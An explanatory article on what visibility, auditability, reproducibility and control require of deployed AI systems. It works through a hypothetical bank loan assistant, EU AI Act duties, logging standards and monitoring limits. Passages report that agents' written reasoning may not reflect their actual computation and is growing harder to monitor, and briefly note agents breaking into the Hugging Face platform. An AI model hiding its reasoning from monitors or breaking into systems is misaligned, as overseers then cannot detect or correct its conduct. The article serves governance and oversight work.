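# Visibility, auditability, reproducibility and control: what they require of deployed AI systems

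## What is asked of deployed AI systems, and of whom

Visibility, auditability, reproducibility and control are four requirements that lawmakers, standards bodies and auditors place on organisations that deploy AI systems. Roughly, an organisation should know what its systems are doing, let others check them, be able to repeat their results, and keep the power to stop or correct them. These requirements are distinct, although people often group them under words such as "transparency" or "governance". A company can spend a lot of money on one and have almost none of the others, and the differences quickly become clear when something goes wrong.

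### The parts of a system and who sees them

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a page of text, into an output, such as a summary or a score. Organisations rarely use a model on its own. An AI system is the model together with the software, instructions, data sources and tools around it, as people use it. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) gives the example of a program that predicts equipment failure. The prediction does little by itself. The risk comes from how operators interpret it, how maintenance schedules change in response and how false alarms affect trust.

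In a hypothetical example, a bank's engineers have built a loan assistant. For each personal loan application, the assistant fetches the relevant pages of the bank's lending policy and the applicant's records. It adds standing instructions that the engineers wrote and sends everything to a model that another company runs on its own computers. The model can call other programs, known as tools, but here the only one is a repayment calculator. The model returns a draft recommendation to lend or refuse, with reasons, which a loan officer reads before deciding. The assistant handles 10,000 applications a day.

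In March the bank refuses an applicant, and in October she complains that the refusal was a mistake. By then the assistant has drafted about two million more recommendations, the bank has revised its lending policy, and the model company has replaced the model.

No one in this arrangement has all the information. The model company knows how it trained the model and when it last changed it, and it sees incoming requests, but it does not know what happened to any applicant. The bank has the policy, the instructions, the records and the officer's decision, but cannot look inside the model. A regulator sees mostly what the two companies provide on request, and the applicant has only a letter.

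The EU AI Act calls two of these parties the "provider" and the "deployer". A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in its work. One organisation can be both. In the text of the Act compiled in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The bank built the assistant, so it is very likely both the assistant's provider and its deployer, while the model company is the provider of the model only.

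If the bank had bought a finished assistant, the seller would be the provider. The bank would become the provider only if it put its own name on the product, modified it substantially, or used a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. Most of the Act's duties fall on providers, so a bank that thinks of itself as merely a customer of the model company may badly underestimate its obligations. Article 25 gives the bank some help by requiring the two companies to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access it needs to meet those obligations.

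### Four requirements and one complaint

Visibility means that the people responsible can know which AI systems are running, for whom, and what they are doing. The head of lending should be able to tell, without an investigation, that the assistant was involved in the complainant's application and how it was treating similar applications in March.

A system is auditable if someone independent can check claims about it against adequate evidence. Suppose the bank replies that an officer read her file and that the policy in force at the time supported the refusal. An outside examiner should be able to check both claims against records made in March.

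Reproducibility means that repeating a stated procedure gives the same result within a stated tolerance. For example, the bank might run her March file a hundred times through the March model, policy and instructions, and require the same recommendation in at least ninety-five runs. Demanding identical wording would be too strict because, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, the same model can give different outputs for the same input. They instead define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties when conditions vary in a controlled way.

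Control is the ability of authorised people to limit, approve, stop, correct and reverse what a system does. The loan officer could have set the draft aside in March. In October, an authorised person can reopen the refusal, fix whatever caused it and halt the assistant if the fault is still causing harm.

Suppose instead that the bank has only a wall of live screens. In March, its managers can watch every application come in and every recommendation go out, but the screens keep nothing past midnight, so the bank has visibility only into the current day. An examiner who arrives in October finds no evidence of what happened in March. Refusals go out automatically, and staff cannot hold or recall them. Nobody recorded which versions were running, so nobody can reproduce the result.

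Another bank sends a sealed record of every decision to an outside archive that none of its staff open. The examiner can use these records to establish exactly what happened to the complainant. But in March the managers could not have said how many people the assistant was refusing or which branches were using it, and they cannot stop it. The model company has since withdrawn the March model, so running the case again would prove nothing about the original decision.

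In another scenario, the engineers freeze the whole set-up: one model on the bank's own machines, one set of instructions, one copy of the policy and no randomness. The assistant then refuses the complainant's file every time it is submitted. If the frozen policy was out of date, the assistant makes the same error on every run. The bank kept no log, so no examiner can show that this file is the one the assistant received in March. Head office has lost track of where the assistant is in use, and staff can neither change the set-up nor overrule it.

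The remaining bank can control its assistant but lacks visibility, auditability and reproducibility. Any officer can overrule a draft, any manager can halt the assistant, and in October somebody grants the complainant her loan as an apology. But nobody can tell her why the bank refused her. Without records or a way to recreate the run, the bank cannot find other applicants affected by the same fault, and an examiner has no evidence to review. The managers also cannot see the assistant's daily work, so they don't know when to halt it.

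### The articles of the EU AI Act

The Act puts its heaviest duties on AI systems used for purposes it lists as high-risk, such as hiring. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, reminds its members that the list also includes evaluating people's creditworthiness. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but a system that recommends whether to lend is unlikely to qualify.

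The Act does not sort its duties under the four words used here, so the last column below gives only the nearest fit.

| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | Falls on | Nearest requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Write technical documentation before the system goes into use, and keep it current | Provider | Auditability |
| 12 | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Provider | Visibility, auditability |
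| 13 | Supply instructions that let deployers interpret the output and use it properly | Provider | Visibility |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Control |
| 17 | Run a documented quality management system | Provider | Supports all four |
| 18 | Keep the documentation for ten years | Provider | Auditability |
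| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider | Auditability |
| 26 | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep logs, tell the people affected | Deployer | Visibility, auditability, control |

Reproducibility has the weakest legal basis. No article in the table requires the bank to be able to recreate the March refusal. The closest provisions are Article 9, which requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, and Article 15, which requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life. Both concern the system's general behaviour, so they are of little use to someone asking about a single decision.

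The retention periods in Articles 18 and 19 are also hard to reconcile. A provider must be able to show how it built a system ten years later, but after six months it may be free to delete the record of what the system did. Deployers have the same six-month minimum, so the record may already be gone when a complaint arrives after seven months. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, however, the period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose". A bank that knows refused applicants sometimes complain late would struggle to defend six months as appropriate.

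Banks keep their logs as part of the records that EU financial services law already requires, so how long they keep them may depend on that law. If they comply with that law's internal governance rules, the Act treats them as having met their duty to monitor the system and most of their quality management duty. However, a bank's existing arrangements may not cover its AI systems. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-market companies have retention policies but often lack proof that those policies cover the relevant AI systems.

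### What applies today, and what does not yet

None of the duties in that table applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days earlier. It did so on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Standards matter because a provider that follows one cited in the EU's Official Journal can claim a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without such standards, every provider has to work out its own way to show that it complies.

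| Duty | Falls on | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices; support AI literacy among staff | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models | Model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Providers of systems that interact with people | 2 August 2026 |
| Offer human intervention and an explanation in consumer credit | Lenders, through national law | 20 November 2026 |
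| Articles 11–14, 17–19 and 26, stand-alone high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, high-risk systems in regulated products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The loan assistant is a stand-alone system, so the 2 December 2027 date applies to it. The regulated products in the last row include medical devices and toys.

Few of the duties already in force apply to the assistant. The amended Article 4 still obliges providers and deployers to take their own measures on AI literacy, although the law firm Cooley describes this duty as having shifted towards the Commission and the member states. The article does not require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system is in force whatever the system's risk class. That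 duty covers chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people, which an assistant that drafts notes for loan officers does not do.

The consumer credit rules in a separate law, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, come closest to what the complainant wants. Member states must apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can obtain human intervention, according to the European Parliament's summary. Global Relay, a compliance company, reports that the consumer also has a right to a comprehensible explanation of the assessment and of how the automated processing works. A bank with no record of its assistant's work will struggle to give that explanation. The directive takes effect through national laws, and not every country was on time. In early October the Commission gave Spain two months to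 adapt its rules, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026).

If the bank refused the complainant in March 2026, she was too early for all of this. She can still use EU data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in place, to ask for a copy of the personal data that the bank holds on her. A refusal in March 2028 would fall after both dates, but the Act's high-risk articles might still not cover it. Under the amended Article 111, a system already in service before December 2027 stays outside them until its design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

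It is unclear whether a new version of the hosted model counts as a significant change. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the test is substantial modification, which the Act defines partly by what the provider planned for in its initial conformity assessment, the formal demonstration that a system meets the requirements. But an assistant that entered service in 2026 never went through one. Banks and regulators will probably have to argue the point case by case, and until they settle it, two banks with near-identical assistants could have quite different obligations.

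### Voluntary frameworks and a rule outside the EU

Organisations that want a structure before 2027, or that work outside Europe, often turn to two voluntary documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, which groups risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. There is no fine for ignoring it, but a customer can require it in a contract. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. Independent certifiers can audit an organisation against it.

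Such a certificate is evidence about how the bank manages AI in general, but it does not establish that the assistant handled one application correctly in March. It also does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Bisconti and Galisai explain that this presumption comes from a standard's citation in the Official Journal, not from the standard itself.

Binding duties can also come from laws that are not about AI. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, extended in 1976, entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons, with no exception for lenders that use a model. An American bank with the same loan assistant therefore already has to give accurate reasons for each refusal within weeks of the application.

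## Visibility: which AI systems are running and what they are doing

Visibility comes first of the four requirements because an organisation can't keep records of a system it doesn't know it has, let alone stop it.

Much of the current thinking about visibility goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which defined it as information about where, why, how and by whom certain AI agents are used. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, such as one that books a holiday rather than just suggesting one. The loan assistant is barely an agent, since it can only draft recommendations and use a calculator, but the same questions apply to it.

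Visibility is what particular people inside an organisation can know about its AI systems, as distinct from transparency to the public. A bank could publish a web page about its assistant while its head of lending has no idea which branches use it. Chan and colleagues treat "visibility" and "transparency" as near-synonyms, but they separate both from explainability, which is whether anyone can understand why a system produced a particular output. With visibility, the head of lending would know that the assistant recommended refusing 31% of yesterday's applicants, but explaining why it recommended refusing one of them is usually much harder.

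Logging is also distinct from visibility. Chan and colleagues count activity logs as a visibility measure, alongside identifiers and live monitoring, but they also point out that live monitoring does not require storing anything. A messaging app can delete a harmful message immediately without keeping the chat. The bank with the unopened archive had full logs but no visibility, because nobody read them.

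In practice, then, visibility comes down to three questions: which systems exist, who is acting, and what is happening now.

### Which systems exist

The usual way to track which AI systems are running is to keep an inventory. The loan assistant's entry would list its owner, its purpose, its model and version, the data it reads, the branches that use it, and the date someone last confirmed these details. The date matters because inventories become outdated quickly. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. A developer connects to a model with a personal or team key, the experiment becomes a product feature, and nobody registers it.

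Some governments publish their inventories. US federal agencies list their AI uses, and Dutch public bodies describe their algorithms in a national register. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, providers will have to enter most stand-alone high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities will have to register their use of them. Citizens can learn from these registers that a system exists, but each organisation declares its own systems, so readers can't tell how complete a register is.

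Bandara and colleagues propose finding AI systems from the traces they leave. Many engineering teams already send records of their model calls to commercial monitoring services to help find bugs. Each record identifies the model and the program that called it, so software can compare these records with the inventory and add any missing systems. The design is conceptual, and it finds only systems whose builders connected them to such a service. It would miss an employee using a chatbot in a browser. To find that use, the bank would need network records, expense claims for subscriptions, or an honest account from the employee, and none of these reliably reveals use on a personal phone.

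The extent of undeclared AI use is still poorly measured. Bandara and colleagues write that surveys consistently find "a significant proportion" of companies' working AI systems to be unknown to security and compliance staff. This description is imprecise, and it covers systems that engineers built, not chatbots that staff use on their own. Staff who hide a tool from their employer also have reason to hide it in their employer's survey, so a bank that runs one should probably treat the result as a minimum.

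### Who is acting

An agent identifier is a label attached to an AI agent's outputs so that others can tell that an AI system is involved and, ideally, which one. According to Chan and colleagues, the identifier's designers have to decide which outputs carry the label, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent is involved. They can also link the label to a card that describes the underlying system, the agent's permissions and the people behind it. A regulator that hears of an agent running a financial scam could then match the label on the transactions to the card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

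Suppose the assistant inside the bank makes every calculator request through one shared account. The calculator's operators can see that the assistant made 10,000 requests today, but not which loan officer each one was for. To fix this, the engineers would attach the assistant's version, a run number and the officer's own account to each request. An investigator will want to know both which software made the request and on whose authority.

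*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on identifiers. It covers 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent in public documents and correspondence with the companies, but ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments.

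For 21 of the 30 agents, no documentation was found that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Only seven publish stable technical details, such as network addresses, that let websites recognise them. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs each request cryptographically, and websites can check the signature against a published key. The signature confirms that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but doesn't identify the person who asked for it.

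A bank can also lack visibility into the AI systems its customers use. When an applicant's own agent fills in the online loan form, the bank often cannot tell that an agent did it.

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the index's 1,350 fields, including 135 of the 240 that concern safety. Products sold to businesses were the worst documented, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat products. An undocumented feature may still exist, but a customer choosing a product can't rely on it.

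### What is happening now

Live monitoring software examines activity as it happens and alerts someone, or blocks the action, when something looks wrong. Chan and colleagues think it works best for violations of clear rules, such as a limit on which tools an agent may use, because the monitor has to decide immediately. It can also look for unusual patterns, but charts of activity can make these seem easier to catch than they are.

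Suppose the assistant normally recommends refusing 30% of its 10,000 daily applications, or 3,000. The daily count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 46 (√(10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7)). An engineer who wants few false alarms might set the alert to go off above 3,137 refusals, three standard deviations over the average, which would happen by chance about once in two years. If an out-of-date policy page then causes fifty wrongful refusals a day, the count rises only to about 3,050, which is too low to trigger the alert.

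Looking at each branch separately helps less than one would hope. A branch with twenty applications a day expects six refusals, and under the same rule it would need thirteen to set off the alert. If a fault pushes that branch's refusal rate from 30% to 40%, the engineer can detect it by pooling 25 days of results, by which time about fifty people have had a wrongful refusal. (Real applications are less regular than coin tosses, so real alerts need even more slack.)

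A simple rule could raise an alert whenever the assistant fetches a policy page that is not the current version. This would catch the same fault on the first application, but somebody has to think of the rule beforehand. The bank needs both kinds of alert, and it should not expect either to detect a problem that affects only one applicant in March.

Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents have no usage monitoring, or only notify users who reach their usage limit. Monitoring also works only when it is switched on. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its monitoring of agents' reasoning would probably have caught the agents' July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face if it had been running.

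### When the model belongs to someone else

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests advanced models before their release. Its May 2026 paper, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, draws partly on 25 expert interviews and lists four places where an overseer can look. The bank has good access to only some of them.

| Where to look | What the bank sees | What the model company sees |
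|---|---|---|
| Internal activations (the numbers inside the model as it works) | Nothing | Everything, though much of it is hard to interpret |
| Reasoning text the model writes before it answers | All, a summary or nothing, depending on the product | The full text |
| Actions | Calculator requests, the draft and the officer's decision | The requests and the draft, but not the decision |
| Messages between agents | None, since the assistant works alone | None |

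Model companies have reasons to withhold the reasoning text. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information, as Davies and Bearman acknowledge. In the index, ten of the 30 agents provide detailed records of their actions with visible reasoning, while six show summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool use. A summary may be good, but the bank cannot compare it with the original, so it has to trust the model company about what was left out.

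The bank also relies on the company to say truthfully which model it is using. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways to govern AI models in use and found that fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them. That readiness depends on the cooperation of the company running the model, and one threat the paper considers is that the company lies about which model it runs. Outright deception by a large supplier seems unlikely, and an unannounced update is a more realistic worry. The bank can address this in the written agreement that Article 25 of the AI Act requires, by asking for notice of model changes and for an examiner's access to the raw reasoning.

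Staufer and colleagues observe that businesses using HubSpot's agent-building product cannot inspect the model's behaviour, and that HubSpot cannot anticipate every use its customers make of the product.

### Whether visible reasoning shows what a model is doing

Even if the bank gets the full reasoning text, also known as the chain of thought, the reason stated there may not be why the assistant recommended a refusal. A supervisor who reads that the applicant's income "varies too much" could be wrong to take this as the reason.

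Davies and Bearman set out five conditions for a model's written reasoning to be useful in monitoring. The model must write its reasoning down, and must need to do so to solve hard problems. People must be able to read the text. The text must match the computation the model performed. The monitor reading it must catch harmful behaviour. Finally, reading the text must improve on watching the model's actions alone. Failing one condition undermines the others, so even an excellent monitor is of little use if the text does not reflect the computation.

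*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, described reading a model's reasoning as a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile safety method. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the reasoning worked substantially better than monitoring only actions and final outputs in almost every setting tested. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models had little ability to control what their reasoning text contained, which was reassuring for anyone relying on that text for monitoring.

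By the end of 2026, the outlook for monitoring models through their written reasoning had worsened. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how much they can control what they write. Models that predict text better in their initial training also reason better without writing, and some design changes also improve this ability. Later training can give models more control over what they write. Wang and colleagues call these two measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

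AISI reached a compatible conclusion from its own tests. Its December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Davies and Bearman quote similar statements from developers about their own models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, and Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor, although its reasoning remains legible.

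Most of this evidence concerns the most advanced models, often working on long tasks, so it does not show that a short note about a personal loan misstates its grounds. But it does mean the bank should not assume the note is accurate. Outsiders can't easily check whether such notes are accurate either. Davies and Bearman recommend five measurements, and found that at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has published each, but none of the three publishes them all. Outsiders can't repeat these measurements without the raw text.

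If the assistant's visible reasoning gives the applicant's nationality as a ground for refusal, a supervisor has good reason to halt the assistant at once, but reasoning that mentions only income and debts is weak evidence that nationality played no part. It is better to test this directly by changing only the nationality in the file, running both versions many times and checking whether the recommendations differ.

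### A consumer chatbot and an unread dashboard

The bank could accurately monitor every request to its approved assistant and still lack visibility, because the definition covers all the AI systems that are running, not only the approved ones. For example, a loan officer who finds the assistant slow might paste applications into a consumer chatbot and copy its answers into the file. The bank would then mistake the chatbot's answers for the officer's judgement.

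The bank could catch part of this by comparing counts. If officers decided 10,000 applications today and the assistant drafted 9,940 recommendations, 60 decisions were made without it, and someone should find out how. But the counts will match if an officer also runs the assistant and ignores its recommendation. The bank's best source is then the officer, who is more likely to be honest if admitting it leads to a faster approved tool rather than a disciplinary hearing.

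Suppose a bank has no undeclared tools, and its dashboard shows two supervisors every application, draft and alert. Spending one minute reading each application would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working full time. The two supervisors therefore can't know what the assistant is doing in each case, even though they have access to all the information. They may well know how it is doing overall if the dashboard reduces the flow to a few figures and alerts that two people can follow.

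So "ability to know" has to mean the ability of actual people in the hours they have. (How many cases a reviewer can properly judge is a question of control.) The bank can measure this ability by having an engineer put a file with a known fault into the test traffic and time how long a supervisor takes to notice it. If nobody notices within a week, the bank does not have visibility into that kind of fault, whatever the dashboard displays.

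### Watching systems without watching people

A serious objection to visibility into AI systems is that it easily becomes surveillance of the people who use them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if agents take over many of a person's activities, information about the agents is nearly information about the person, and it is easier to collect because it passes through a few companies. They warn that governments or deployers could abuse it. Ansari adds that monitoring each request to a model affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring how a company trained it.

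Monitoring at the bank would affect the staff first. The bank could record everybody's screen to catch the officer using the chatbot. It could also turn the record of who overrules the assistant into a performance score, but officers would quickly learn to stop overruling it. The bank would then have damaged the human check it most needs by trying to observe it more closely. Monitoring also puts applicants at risk, since their files could leak from any tool that copies them.

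The objection is much stronger against some measures than others. An inventory of systems needs almost no personal data beyond an owner's name. Daily refusal rates need only totals, although in a branch with two officers a total nearly identifies an individual. Bandara and colleagues designed their discovery tool to read configuration details but not the content of requests. For records that identify people, Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how many anyone can see and in how much detail, and releasing identifiable ones only on request and for a compelling reason.

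The remaining gap is undeclared use on personal devices. The bank could close it only by inspecting its employees' phones. It would do better to accept that its inventory is incomplete, offer staff a tool good enough that few of them want another, and tell examiners plainly about the gap.

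## Logging: a record of what the system did

Live monitoring helps the bank's managers while a fault is happening. But when the refused applicant complains in October, the managers need a record that the bank's software made in March. A log is a record of events that software produces automatically and keeps in time order. An event is a single occurrence, such as a request, a model call or a loan officer's decision.

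Nearly all software keeps logs, but mostly to help engineers find out why it crashed. Such a log might record that a model call took nine seconds and failed twice. The applicant wants to know which income figure and which policy page led to the decision to refuse her, and a log will show this only if somebody designed it to. The EU AI Act leaves most of that design to the provider.

### Article 12, clause by clause

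Paragraph 1 of Article 12, as it stands on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The provider must build this capability into the system. A spreadsheet that loan officers fill in by hand would not satisfy the requirement, nor would a logging feature that engineers remove after the trial.

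Under paragraph 2, logging must help people identify situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or has changed substantially. For the loan assistant, that could mean a jump in refusals for one nationality or the arrival of a new model version. Logging must also support post-market monitoring, the provider's continuing check that a system in use still meets the Act's requirements, and let the deployer monitor daily operation. The level of traceability, the ability to follow a result back to the versions, data and people behind it, must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", but paragraph 2 doesn't specify any fields that a log must contain.

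Paragraph 3 specifies what to log only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The paragraph doesn't cover a loan assistant, but the bank could sensibly record similar details, because its examiner will also want to know which reference material the system used and who confirmed the outcome.

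The 2026 amendments did not change this wording, as Osborne Clarke's compiled text shows. Article 13 of the same text requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret its logs. If the bank had bought its assistant, it could use that clause to demand something better than an unlabelled file of codes.

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), offers more practical help in a non-binding guide. It lists nineteen things that a record often contains, including the model's version and configuration, the source of the input data and the output. Its more useful advice is to start from the organisation's risk assessment. For each measure that reduces a risk, the organisation should decide whether anyone will need proof that a particular event happened and, if so, log that event. If the bank relies on a nightly update to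 keep the assistant's copy of the lending policy current, it should log each update.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 covers providers and Article 26(6) covers deployers, in nearly the same words. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can override the six-month minimum in both. Neither article defines when the six months begin, but the natural reading is that the period starts separately for each log entry.

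Both duties cover only logs "under their control", in the wording the European Commission reproduces. The bank controls the logs its own software writes. The model company keeps a separate log of the same calls, but Article 19 doesn't bind it because it supplies a model and not the high-risk system, so it might delete that log after thirty days. The bank should therefore record everything it will need from the model company's reply as soon as the reply arrives, above all the version of the model that answered.

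The bank keeps its logs under financial services law, but an EU rule on financial firms' computer security sets no fixed retention period. The rule, also numbered Article 12 and reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Logging*, requires each firm to identify the events it will log, set a retention period and protect the data, all in light of the log's purpose. The bank therefore has to choose a period and justify it. American lenders have a firmer starting point because the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally requires them to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months.

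### The two draft standards

Two technical standards should eventually turn these general duties into engineering instructions: the European prEN 18229-1 (CEN, *AI trustworthiness framework*) and the international ISO/IEC 24970 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one ties it to the AI Act and contains the mapping that can lead to a presumption of conformity. When he wrote in June 2026, the international standard had just become a final draft and the European one had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote.

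The European draft entered its enquiry on 28 May 2026, and a standards catalogue lists its publication date as 30 May 2027. Under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the standards bodies can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version if the enquiry goes well. This saves months, but the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. CEN-CENELEC had adopted the related standard on quality management by 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

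The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, after a standard is published, the Commission reviews its substance before submitting it for citation in the Official Journal. If the logging standard appears on schedule, the Commission will have about six months to do this before the high-risk rules start to apply to the loan assistant. A bank that waits for the citation before designing its logs would take a considerable risk.

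The European draft defines an event unusually broadly, to include an expected change that does not occur. For example, a policy update that should have run overnight but didn't is an event. Ordinary logs are bad at recording such events, because a program that never starts writes no log entries.

The draft describes traceability more narrowly than the applicant might want. It says that under Article 12, logs should let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that requirement without recording her income. But the draft also counts economic interference with someone's fundamental rights as harm whether or not the person knows about it, which suggests that records should be detailed enough to find people who never complained.

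The draft also requires that, where a harm would be irreversible, logs be kept until someone can identify and attribute it. Whether a wrongful refusal is irreversible depends on what happened next. Someone who borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate can recover the difference, at least in principle, but someone who lost a job because she couldn't replace her car may not get the job back. If regulators accept the second case as typical, a six-month retention period will look very short.

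The international draft gives more technical detail. A log entry can consist of a timestamp, a label for the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. Ordinary operation (such as a user's request), automated monitoring and human intervention can all trigger an entry. The provider must also document why it logs some events and not others, how accurate the timestamps are and what happens when the log's storage fills up. Full storage would leave the bank with an awkward choice between stopping the assistant, which would keep thousands of applicants waiting, and letting it run without a record.

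According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, organisations should keep long term only the logs they need for regulatory or legal purposes, and should give them to outsiders only if the recipients can store them securely and delete them afterwards.

The international draft's introduction acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. This is true, and it is a problem because they cannot go back and log what they missed. That is a reason to record more than seems necessary in the first months and trim later, although data protection law favors recording less.

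### The applicant's six entries

Suppose the bank did log the complainant's application properly on 12 March 2026. Every entry includes her application number and a run number, so an investigator can find all six entries among the day's 60,000.

| Time | Event | What the entry holds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Request received | Officer's account, branch, assistant version 3.2, reference to the applicant's file | Who asked for a recommendation, and about whom? |
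| 10:14:03 | Documents retrieved | Lending policy section 4.2, revision 6; income €1,950 a month; existing repayments €410 a month | Which rules and which facts did the model receive? |
| 10:14:04 | Model called | Model and version requested, instructions version 18, temperature 0.2 | Which model did the assistant ask for, and with what settings? |
| 10:14:07 | Calculator called | Input: €12,000 over 48 months at 7.9%; result: €292.39 a month | Was the arithmetic right? |
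| 10:14:11 | Draft returned | Version that answered; "refuse"; stated reason: repayments are 36% of income, above the 35% limit | What did the assistant recommend, and on what stated ground? |
| 10:21:40 | Officer decided | Officer's account; draft open for 41 seconds; refused; draft unchanged | Who decided, and did they depart from the draft? |

(Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's output varies from run to run.)

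An investigator can check the sums from this alone. The applicant's existing and new repayments come to €702.39, which is 36% of €1,950, so the calculator and the model both worked correctly. The error is in the second entry. The assistant applied revision 6 of the bank's policy, but the policy history, a version link of the kind that good documentation provides, shows that revision 7 had replaced it ten days earlier, on 2 March, and raised the limit to 40%. The officer accepted the result.

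The bank can use the same field to find everyone else affected, by searching its log for applications after 2 March in which the assistant fetched revision 6. If the old page caused fifty wrongful refusals a day until the end of the month, that makes about 1,500 people, most of whom have probably never complained.

Suppose the bank kept its logs for exactly six months. It deleted her entries on 12 September, before her complaint arrived on 15 October. The bank still has her application, the refusal letter and the officer's name. From these an examiner could recalculate the 36% and notice that it falls under the 40% limit. But the examiner couldn't tell whether the assistant fetched an old page, the model misread a current one, or the officer remembered the old limit, and each of these problems needs a different repair.

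With 3,000 refusals a day, the bank would have to reassess about 90,000 March files one by one to find the other 1,500. It would have no particular reason to start, since a single unexplained error looks isolated.

### Metadata or full content

The bank could have logged much less by keeping only metadata, which describes an event without reproducing its content. Metadata includes the time, the model version, the length of the text and the number of documents fetched. Logging full content means keeping the policy pages, the applicant's records and the complete draft. Storage cost hardly affects the choice. At forty kilobytes of text per application, or roughly twenty pages, six months of full content comes to about 73 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

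Many engineers will face this choice when they use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes shared formats for the records programs send to monitoring services. It describes each operation as a "span" with a start and an end, and gives all the spans from one request the same trace number. Its conventions for generative AI include fields for the type of operation, the temperature, the amount of text going in and out, and the reason the model stopped. They also have separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that responded, which matters when a company points an old name at a new version without announcing it.

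By default, software that follows these conventions does not record the instructions, inputs and outputs. A developer can record them on the span, or store them elsewhere and record only a reference. The default is sensible for privacy, but a bank that kept it would log that the assistant had fetched some text on 12 March without logging which policy revision the text came from.

Two further habits of monitoring tools can catch a bank out. To save money, engineers often set them to keep only a sample of traces, perhaps one in a hundred. That is enough to find a slow server, but it would lose 9,900 of the bank's 10,000 daily applicants. And the conventions deal with what software does, so the officer's decision needs an entry that the bank designs itself. (The project still marked its AI conventions as under development in 2025 and renamed some of the fields that year, so the log should also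 state which edition it follows.)

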